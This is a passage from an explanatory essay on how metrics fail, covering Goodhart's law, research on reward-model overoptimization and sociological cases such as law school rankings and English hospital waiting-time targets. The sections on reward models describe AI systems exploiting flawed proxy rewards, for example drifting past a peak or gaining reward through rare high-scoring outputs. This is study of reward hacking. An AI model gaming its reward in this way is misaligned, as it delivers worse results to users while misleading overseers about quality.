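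The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi comes closest to a worked-out defence of dataism. His information ethics treats everything that exists, including trees and people, as an informational object with at least a little worth of its own. However, Floridi wants these objects to survive and flourish. He doesn't rank them by how much data they pass on, and he thinks stronger claims can override their minimal worth.

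### The critics, and whether they have an opponent

In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), danah boyd and Kate Crawford described big data as partly a mythology, a widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Much of their argument is about sampling. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the population, some people have several accounts, some accounts belong to no person, and researchers often could not tell how Twitter had selected the tweets it gave them. Collecting more tweets reduces random error but does not reduce this kind of bias. In 1936, for example, the American magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to its presidential election poll but predicted the wrong winner.

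In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, José van Dijck (2014) describes datafication as the conversion of social life into online data, such as friendships into a list of contacts. She uses "dataism" to mean a belief that such data measures human behaviour objectively, together with trust in the companies and agencies that collect it. She objects that platforms shape the behaviour they record, because their engineers keep adjusting features such as "like" buttons to steer what users do. She also argues that patterns never simply emerge from data. In one of her examples, researchers found that people who had searched for "home mortgage" were looking for furnishings three months later and patio accessories after six. She thinks the researchers were answering an unstated question about what new homeowners need to buy.

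Van Dijck is right that somebody chose the question and that advertisers had an interest in it, but it may still be true that people search for patio furniture six months after taking out a mortgage. Her point about trust is harder to answer, because however accurate the data became, users could not tell from it whether those holding it deserved their trust. She was writing after Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 that American intelligence had access to vast amounts of communications data.

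The German philosopher Byung-Chul Han goes furthest. In *Psychopolitics* (2014), he argues that the Enlightenment used statistics to free knowledge from myth, and that dataism has turned data into a new myth. He thinks data can only be added up, whereas people understand themselves through stories, so recording every step and heartbeat brings someone no nearer to knowing who they are. He also follows Hegel in ranking correlation as the lowest form of knowledge, because it shows that two things go together without helping us understand either. In *What You'll Do Next*, Brooks similarly feared that people who replace narrative with empirical data will find it hard to think about personal responsibility. Neither writer offers much evidence that keeping records has these effects, and people can count their steps while still understanding their lives through stories.

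Defenders of data can reply that nobody holds the whole view these critics attack. It combines Anderson's theory of knowledge, Google's business practices and a view of the universe taken from unnamed people whom Harari calls "high-tech gurus and Silicon Valley prophets" in a Financial Times essay, excerpted on Seenthis under the title *#Dataism*. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, whose enthusiastic book *Big Data* (2013) is van Dijck's main target, said that it is often enough to know what happens without knowing why, but they rejected the idea that theory was at an end.

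Even Aaron Swartz, whom Harari once called dataism's first martyr, did not value data as a good in itself. Swartz was an American programmer who died in 2013 while facing prosecution for downloading academic articles in bulk. He cared about who got to use the knowledge, and in a 2008 manifesto he complained that publishers locked up scientific work and that people in poor countries could not read it.

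The reply works against the claim about value, which has no clear defender among the people its critics name. It is weaker against the claim about knowledge, which Anderson made in print. It mostly fails to answer boyd and Crawford and van Dijck, who were writing about what researchers, companies and governments do. An analyst can treat tweets as a fair sample of public opinion without holding any philosophy of data, and the sample will be just as biased. An organisation can also come to collect data for its own sake without anyone deciding that it should, which is close to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

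## The statistical criticism: proxies fail when they are pushed hard

Even a well-chosen metric can become a poor guide to its goal if people optimise it too hard. Statistical critics work out what happens to the goal as people or machines select more strongly for a high score.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

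Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each score reflects partly ability and partly luck on the day. The top scorers are probably able but were probably also lucky, so an employer who hires them is selecting for luck as well as ability. Manheim and Garrabrant think this kind of failure is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation, just as a straight line can fit a curve well over a short stretch and miss it badly further out. In other cases conditions change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can handle and the gauge starts to read too low. A reward model trained only on fairly short answers may learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when the extra paragraphs are padding.

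Causal failure happens when acting on a system breaks the relationship that made the metric useful. An engineer who uses past wind speeds to plan a wind farm has to allow for the turbines, because enough of them will slow the wind and can make a previously accurate model wrong. Similarly, if a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, their marks in two subjects may both rise, but one mark will then be a less reliable predictor of the other.

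Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials who feared plague offered a cent for every rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the reward. When the scheme ended, the farmed rats became worthless, so their owners released them and the rat population surged.

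Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version, in which someone arranges the options before someone else chooses among them. Suppose a hospital always buys the scanner with the highest rated speed. A supplier who knows this can make its most profitable models fast and leave the others slow. The hospital will then buy the scanners that earn the supplier most, even if speed and profit were previously unrelated.

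Noise and extreme values can make a proxy unreliable even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to it, so they matter most for a training algorithm that only searches for a high score.

### What ordinary noise costs

The damage from noise is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let *G* be an applicant's ability, *Z* the luck, and *M* = *G* + *Z* the test score. Suppose that *G* and *Z* are independent and follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution, with a mean of zero. Someone scores 4. Ability and luck must add up to 4, and since they have identical distributions, neither accounts for more of the total on average. So the average ability of people who score 4 is 2, and in general

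$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{M}{2}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that covers unequal variances. With both means at zero it becomes

$$E[G \mid M] = M \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If luck has three times the variance of ability, the applicant who scores 4 is worth only 1 on average.

The employer in the equal-variance case will be disappointed, but hiring the top scorer is still the right decision. People who score 4 have an average ability of 2, and people who score 3 have an average ability of 1.5. If both variances are 1, the higher scorer is the better applicant about 69 per cent of the time. Raising the pass mark also raises the average ability of those who pass, though by less than their scores suggest. This sort of noise makes a metric exaggerate progress, but it cannot make average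 ability fall as scores rise.

### When errors can be enormous

That reassuring result depends on how the noise is distributed. In a normal distribution, very large errors almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve as values get larger, so huge values occasionally occur, as in financial returns. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

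Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this does to selection. Suppose that the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed, and that the goal has sufficiently lighter tails. Then, as the minimum score *t* rises,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[G \mid G + Z \ge t] = E[G]$$

In the limit, extremely strong selection on the proxy gives the same average result as no selection at all.

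The table below shows this for a normally distributed goal with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has variance 3 in both columns. In the right-hand column, the noise follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the chance of exceeding a large value is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of that value.

| Minimum score | Average goal with normal noise | Average goal with heavy-tailed noise |
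|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.03 |

A goal with this distribution practically never reaches 10. With heavy-tailed noise, anyone who scores 100 therefore owes most of that score to a rare, large error, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how good they are. Moderate selection helped, since a minimum score of 4 raised the average from 0 to 0.8, but stricter selection reversed most of that gain.

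The same problem undermines a common safeguard in AI training. Developers worry that a model will exploit mistakes in its reward, so they penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

*P(x)* is the probability that the trained model gives answer *x*, and *Q(x)* is the probability that the original model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the original almost never gives.

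Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous average reward while barely differing from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. For example, suppose a mistake in the reward gives one kind of answer a million points, and the original model produces such answers one time in a billion. A new model that produces them one time in 100,000 gains 10 points on average, even if its other answers are no better than before, and its KL divergence from the original is below 0.0001.

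The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty would more likely move the model a long way from the original, and performance on the goal might still improve. They also examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, which mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for strings with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would have meant a KL divergence of more than 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic failure of this kind is therefore a greater worry for other rewards, such as trading profits, than for the reward models they tested.

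### Pushing a reward model past its peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect of optimisation pressure on models from the GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

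They optimised for the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, and the KL divergence of the chosen answers is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to increase the proxy reward.

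In both cases the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, even as the proxy reward went on rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant *α* describes the gain from optimisation and *β* the damage, and both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than without optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup> and falls to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

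Larger proxies did less damage, and training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger model might exploit the proxy sooner. A KL penalty worked only as a way of stopping early, and did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given distance.

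Normally distributed noise that is independent of the goal cannot explain a fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the answers drift away from the kind the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems.

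Their results also don't capture the gap between what raters choose and what people want, because a gold model trained on raters' choices reproduces the raters' mistakes. So the benefit to users could start falling while the gold reward is still rising.

Later researchers have found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

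Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe neatly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and let each one choose from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

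$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\; K\}}$$

where *C* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The peak gold reward followed the square root of log *C* closely when the gold model's labels contained no noise. With noisy labels the fit was slightly looser, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Either way, returns to data diminish severely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *C*) by only 40 per cent. A developer who wants to optimise harder without going past the peak therefore needs exponentially more data. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one, so they have not shown that the rule holds for reinforcement learning in practice.

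### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can measure some things perfectly and still do harm because it omits others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means sacrificing another.

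Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and quality.

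Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, all four features can reach 5, so optimising the incomplete reward at first raises the total value to 20. But the system can still raise revenue and quality by cutting the other two, so it continues. It ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

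The trade-off worsens as revenue rises. When all four features stand at 5, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by an equal amount. When revenue has reached 7 and diversity has dropped to 1, the same gain reduces diversity by about seven times as much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed reward that omits something of value will eventually push total value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to bring total value that low. Many real cases don't meet the second condition, which limits the damage. If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, the recommender does no worse than 14.1. The theorem also covers only the eventual outcome, and a company might replace the system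 long before then.

A learned reward can mislead even if it leaves nothing out. People often value something as a means, and a system that learns from their choices may treat it as an end. For example, a delivery robot whose trainers like to see it approach the door might learn to wait beside the door. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one simple example, even a slight confusion between means and ends in the reward leads to severely misaligned behaviour. One example can't show how often this happens in practice.

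### A geometric explanation and a rule for stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The paper treats each policy as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

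A two-dimensional version involves a walker in a fenced field. The true goal is to get as far north as possible, but the proxy counts metres north plus metres east. A walker who follows the proxy heads north-east, which also serves the goal, until they meet a fence that runs two metres east for every metre south. The walker then follows the fence, because each metre south still raises the proxy by 1, even though it lowers the true goal by 1.

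Optimising the proxy always raises the true reward until the path reaches a boundary, as long as the proxy points less than 90 degrees away from the true reward. The path bends at the boundary, and each further bend brings a new risk that the true reward will fall. The risk is smaller if the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction.

This leads to a rule for when to stop. The designers choose an angle *θ*, the furthest they think the proxy could be from the true reward. They then stop at policy *i* if the next step would satisfy

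$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward *J* divided by the distance between the two points *η*, and ‖*R*‖ is the length of the proxy's vector. In the field, the angle between north and north-east is 45 degrees and the proxy's vector has length √2, so the threshold is 1. Away from the fence, the walker gains about 1.41 per metre and keeps going. Along the fence, the gain drops to about 0.45 per metre, which is below the threshold, so the walker stops there. If the fence ran due east, the gain would be exactly 1 per metre, and following the fence would neither help nor harm the true goal.

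Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of settings in small artificial environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The researchers made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in various proportions, and the figure depends on that method, so it can't serve as an estimate for commercial AI systems.

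The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle *θ* might decrease. The guarantee also fails if designers underestimate the angle.

### Is there a general law of proxy failure?

John and colleagues argue that proxies fail by the same mechanism in fields as different as schooling, machine learning and evolution. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. The agents need not be people or intend anything. When a peahen chooses a mate by his display, she is the regulator, the peacocks are the agents and the display is a proxy for fitness. They also treat bursts of dopamine in the brain as a proxy for what is worth learning, and addiction as a case in which that proxy fails.

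According to the theory, regulators typically have to use proxies, and rewarding a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal. The proxy and the goal then diverge unless something in the system holds that pressure back. "Failure" here includes partial divergence, so the theory does not imply that every target becomes worthless.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that proxies differ from goals because institutions have to judge people with limited resources and before the long-term results are known. Journal editors, for example, want to know whether a finding will replicate, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried to repeat the experiment. The paper also argues that any measure that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors, so every competitive social system is vulnerable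 to Goodhart's law.

John and colleagues' article appeared with a set of commentaries, and some commentators questioned how far the pattern extends. One objection was that two of the article's examples from biology are not failures. In one of these, newborn marsupials race to their mother's teats, and speed serves as a proxy for their quality. Another objection was that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies, but feedback is not the cause when they go wrong.

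The theory also fits almost any outcome. If a proxy drifts away from its goal, one can say the pressure was too strong, and if it doesn't, that something held the pressure back. The theory is testable only if somebody specifies in advance what will restrain the pressure and how strongly. The formulas for reward models specify this for one narrow case, which makes them better evidence than a long list of examples.

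### When more pressure still helps

These results do not imply that optimising a proxy usually backfires. Kwa and colleagues prove that raising the minimum score improves the average value of the goal without limit if the goal has no upper limit and the error is independent of the goal and has light enough tails. With normally distributed noise, the goal still rises, but more slowly than the proxy, as in the M/2 example.

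Independence is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy. Suppose a test measures the best and worst applicants exactly but makes large random errors about average ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of ability. Even so, nearly everyone with an extremely high score will be an average applicant who got lucky, because exceptional ability is rarer than a lucky error of that size. Above a certain point, raising the pass mark no longer yields better applicants. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence between the errors and the goal explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

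Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete reward can also keep working in two cases. In the first, the machine leaves the omitted features as they were. In the second, people revise the reward often enough, and at each revision they should reward the features that matter most at that moment. The second case also requires that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. In the recommender example, someone would have to notice when all four features had reached 5 and change the reward or switch the system off.

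Benchmarks may have stayed useful partly because choosing between models puts only weak pressure on them. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-*n* sampling, picking the best of 30 versions of a model gives a KL divergence of about 2.4, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000. The comparison is rough, because choosing among models differs from choosing among answers, and thousands of teams working on the same benchmark apply more pressure than one. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which in their experiments used far more KL divergence for a similar gain. But it suggests that a score can remain a fair guide for choosing between finished models even if training directly on that score would soon make it unreliable.

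## The sociological criticism: metrics change the people and institutions they measure

The formulas for reward models assume that the goal stays the same while the proxy is optimised. Sociologists who study metrics doubt that this holds for people and institutions, whose idea of their goal may also change.

Two terms recur in this work. Commensuration means turning different qualities into one quantity, as prices do for haircuts and potatoes. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour when they are measured. Neither requires anyone to cheat. A head teacher who cuts music lessons to make room for maths, because inspectors look at the maths results, is reacting honestly to a measure.

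### Law schools on a single scale

The sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, traced both processes in American law schools. The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked the schools in 1987 and has published a ranking every year since 1990. Espeland and Sauder's 2016 book on the subject, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, law students and other people in the profession.

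For much of that period the magazine based 40 per cent of a school's score on its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Selectivity, mainly the median student's test score and college grades, counted for 25 per cent, graduates' jobs for 20 per cent, and resources such as spending per student for 15 per cent. This is a weighted version of the sums Dawes recommended for prediction. Dawes could check his sums against an outcome, such as how well students later did, but no outcome could show that reputation deserves 40 per cent, because the magazine was defining a good school rather than predicting anything.

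Schools moved scholarship funds from students in financial need to applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They also printed glossy brochures for the academics at other schools who would fill in the reputation survey. Career offices spent hours tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students who were looking for work.

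Admissions staff also gave test scores more weight and became warier of applicants with a low score and an otherwise impressive record. Some schools moved weaker scorers into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its calculation at the time. Others encouraged applications from people they would almost certainly reject, because a low acceptance rate improved a school's score.

Some of this is the gaming that Campbell described, but the larger effect was on what schools were for. One law school might exist to train working people at night for practice in their own city, and another to produce scholars. On the magazine's scale they were better and worse versions of the same thing, and a school that took a chance on people with poor test scores lost places for it. Many deans thought the ranking was silly and still made decisions by it, because applicants, employers and former students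 took it seriously. (C. Thi Nguyen later used this case as an example of value capture.)

A ranking can also create the differences it is meant to measure. The gap between two schools with adjacent ranks may be noise, but if strong applicants then choose the higher one, next year's classes will differ. An academic who has to rate a school she knows little about may rely on its previous rank, so old ranks influence new reputations. After a decade, a close match between rank and quality is therefore poor evidence that the original ranking was accurate.

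Interviews show how people explained their decisions, but they can't show how much of the change the rankings caused. Tuition fees were rising in the same years, and a dean may find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular choice. A comparison with business schools, which several publications rank by different formulas, helps a little. Sauder and Espeland argued in a 2006 article that disagreements between the lists gave business school deans more freedom.

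Law schools could also resist the ranking. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop cooperating with it, and Yale complained that the ranking penalised schools for supporting careers in public-interest law. The magazine changed its formula for the next edition. Yale shared first place in that edition, which suggests that protest is least risky for a school at the top.

### Human development as one number

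The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, is a more sympathetic case of commensuration. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq wanted a rival to national income as the measure of how well a country was doing. His friend Amartya Sen thought a single number was far too crude. Haq replied that only something as crude as national income would displace it, and Sen later admitted that Haq had been right.

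The present formula multiplies three scores, each between 0 and 1, and takes the cube root:

$$\text{HDI} = \left(\frac{L-20}{65} \times E \times \frac{\ln(y/100)}{\ln 750}\right)^{1/3}$$

*L* is life expectancy in years, *E* combines two measures of schooling, and *y* is annual income per person in dollars. The formula sets an exchange rate between life and money. One more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $66 of income in a country with a life expectancy of 55 and an income of $1,000, and as much as about $6,200 in a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000.

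The economist Martin Ravallion criticised trade-offs of this kind in 2012. They are less shocking when expressed as shares of income, about 7 and 10 per cent, and an extra dollar does matter more to a poor person. But no electorate chose these rates, and a newspaper reader who sees only a country's rank won't know they exist.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied who makes such choices. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), she treated the index as a composite indicator that depends on many decisions about what to include and how much each part counts. After years of watching experts build indicators for international bodies, she described two kinds of inertia. Experts tend to measure whatever someone has already collected data on, and the institutions that commission indicators keep turning to people who have built them before. So a country that joins the discussion late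 finds most of the categories already fixed.

Politics also affects what the index includes. Sen regards political freedom as part of development, and in 1991 the UN programme published a separate index of human freedom, but it abandoned it after governments objected. A country's rank in the main index therefore reflects its schools and hospitals but not its political freedom. The index is still better than the measure it replaced, national income alone, which doesn't account for how long people live.

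### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Law school deans mostly knew that a high rank was not the same as a good school. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied what they call surrogation, in which a manager loses sight of such a difference and acts as though the measure of a strategy were the strategy itself.

Suppose a firm wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a satisfaction survey. One manager, whose bonus depends on the survey, games it by persuading happy customers to fill it in, knowing that nobody has become more loyal. Another does the same but believes that loyalty has improved, which is called surrogation. Audits and penalties may stop the first manager, but they give the second no reason to doubt that loyalty has improved.

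In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi and his colleagues reported two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. People paid on a single measure of a strategic aim tended to surrogate, and paying them on several measures of the same aim reduced the tendency. In a 2013 companion paper, the researchers found that people surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy. Experiments like these are short and use invented firms, so they show that pay can lead people to confuse a measure with its aim, but not how long the confusion would last in a manager who meets real customers every week.

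Thomas and Uminsky cite the American bank Wells Fargo as a business where a metric replaced strategy. The bank took cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting relationships. Under intense pressure to cross-sell, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Those employees almost certainly did not believe that the accounts strengthened the bank's relationships with its customers. If anyone at the bank was surrogating, it was more likely the executives who saw the figure rise and took it for loyalty.

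### The English waiting-time targets

In 2000, patients in England waited a mean of 244 days for a hip replacement, according to OHE (2016), a health economics research organisation. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that the government set a maximum wait for planned surgery of 18 months in 2000, then cut it to 15 months in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004, 6 in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Managers whose hospitals missed the targets risked losing their jobs.

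Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning, which also did well at first. They argued that it assumed a measured part of health care can stand for the whole, and that gaming and measurement errors don't matter. Soviet managers had gamed their targets. They would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, because doing too well would raise the next year's target. Their results clustered just above whatever threshold applied, and they let unmeasured qualities decline.

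English hospitals used similar tactics to meet a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, citing Bevan and Hood's research, report that some cancelled planned operations to bring in extra staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances outside, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Edwards and Black (2023), in a medical journal editorial, also describe departments moving patients to potentially unsuitable places just before the limit.

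Economists who asked whether waits had really fallen came to a more favourable conclusion. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same health system and no such targets. If *E* and *S* are the shares of English and Scottish patients on waiting lists who had waited more than six months, the estimated effect of the policy is

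$$(E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

Anything that changed waits equally in both countries, such as a mild winter, cancels out. Propper and colleagues got different estimates from published and unpublished data, but found with both that the targets had reduced long waits. OHE puts the improvement at 6 or 7 percentage points, and mentions a follow-up paper that found no harm to quality as measured by deaths and readmissions. University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* adds that shorter waits, which the policy did not focus on, also fell, which is evidence against the suspicion that hospitals were only moving patients across a threshold. However, England started with longer waits and converged on Scotland's level, so it might have caught up somewhat without targets.

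Steven Kelman and John Friedman reported in 2009 that waits in emergency departments had improved dramatically, and found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

The two sides disagree partly about whose records to believe. A study that relies on hospitals' own reports of waiting times will miss some of the misreporting. The patient survey doesn't settle the matter either, because patients may misremember how long they waited, and even if they all remembered correctly, 69 per cent could still be a great improvement on earlier years. The two sides also use different standards. Bevan and Hood ask whether the figures can be trusted and what hospitals gave up to reach them, while Propper and colleagues ask whether patients waited less than they would have without the policy.

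Later research suggests that a target can distort medical decisions and still help patients. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that the four-hour limit led emergency doctors to admit more patients to hospital, and that deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 per cent. But a national average can improve while an individual hospital fails. At the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, patients went without basic care, and a public inquiry concluded in 2013 that the trust's board had concentrated on national targets and finances at the expense of standards.

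Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. Patients also care about waiting itself, whereas a law school's rank matters only for the applicants and jobs it brings. In AI, the word error rate resembles a waiting time because users mind each wrong word, while a score on a general exam is more like a rank.

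### The values in machine learning papers

If metrics have changed AI research the way rankings changed law schools, some sign of it should appear in how researchers justify their work. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted whatever the writers presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and listed 59 values.

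Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight of the hundred mentioned no social need, and 17 named one without explaining how the work would serve it. The other 15 gave some explanation, but Birhane and colleagues judged only four of those rigorous. Two papers referred to possible harm, and one of them discussed it.

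Coding of this kind depends on judgement, so pairs of coders independently read 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed 87.0 per cent of the time about which values a sentence expressed. That sounds better than it is, because most values are missing from most sentences. If a value occurs in one sentence in ten, two people who assigned it at random at that rate would agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa statistics correct for this:

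$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A version of kappa was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which is moderate, 0.60 for social justification, and 0.79 for discussion of harm. The finding that few papers discuss social needs or harms is therefore more reliable than the detailed list of values.

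Birhane and colleagues also noticed that papers use words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. Accuracy is normally the average over all test cases, each counting equally, so developers can report progress even when a model gets worse for a minority. Suppose a model is right for 95 per cent of a majority that supplies nine-tenths of the test, and for 60 per cent of a minority that supplies the rest, giving a score of 91.5. A new version that gains one point on the majority and loses eight on the minority scores 91.6.

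Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. Many presented efficiency as a way to run bigger models or use more data, and none offered evidence that it would help groups with little money. Over the decade, the share of papers with ties to companies, through funding or authors' employment, nearly doubled to 79 per cent, almost equal to the share with ties to universities.

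These figures describe the content of influential papers, but they don't show that benchmarks influenced what researchers wrote. A paper may leave out social needs because it proves a theorem about matrices and has none to discuss, or because conference papers are short. Birhane and colleagues had no comparison group of rarely cited papers, so they can't show that the field rewards these values with citations. Their sample also ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their work. They didn't interview researchers the way Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans. Interviews would show more directly whether anyone dropped a project because it wouldn't raise a score.

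In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tried to automate similar coding. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, built classifiers that look for telltale words, and ran them on 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. The classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure out of 1 that falls if a program misses relevant sentences or flags irrelevant ones. For at least five of the values, the word lists beat a language model given a few examples.

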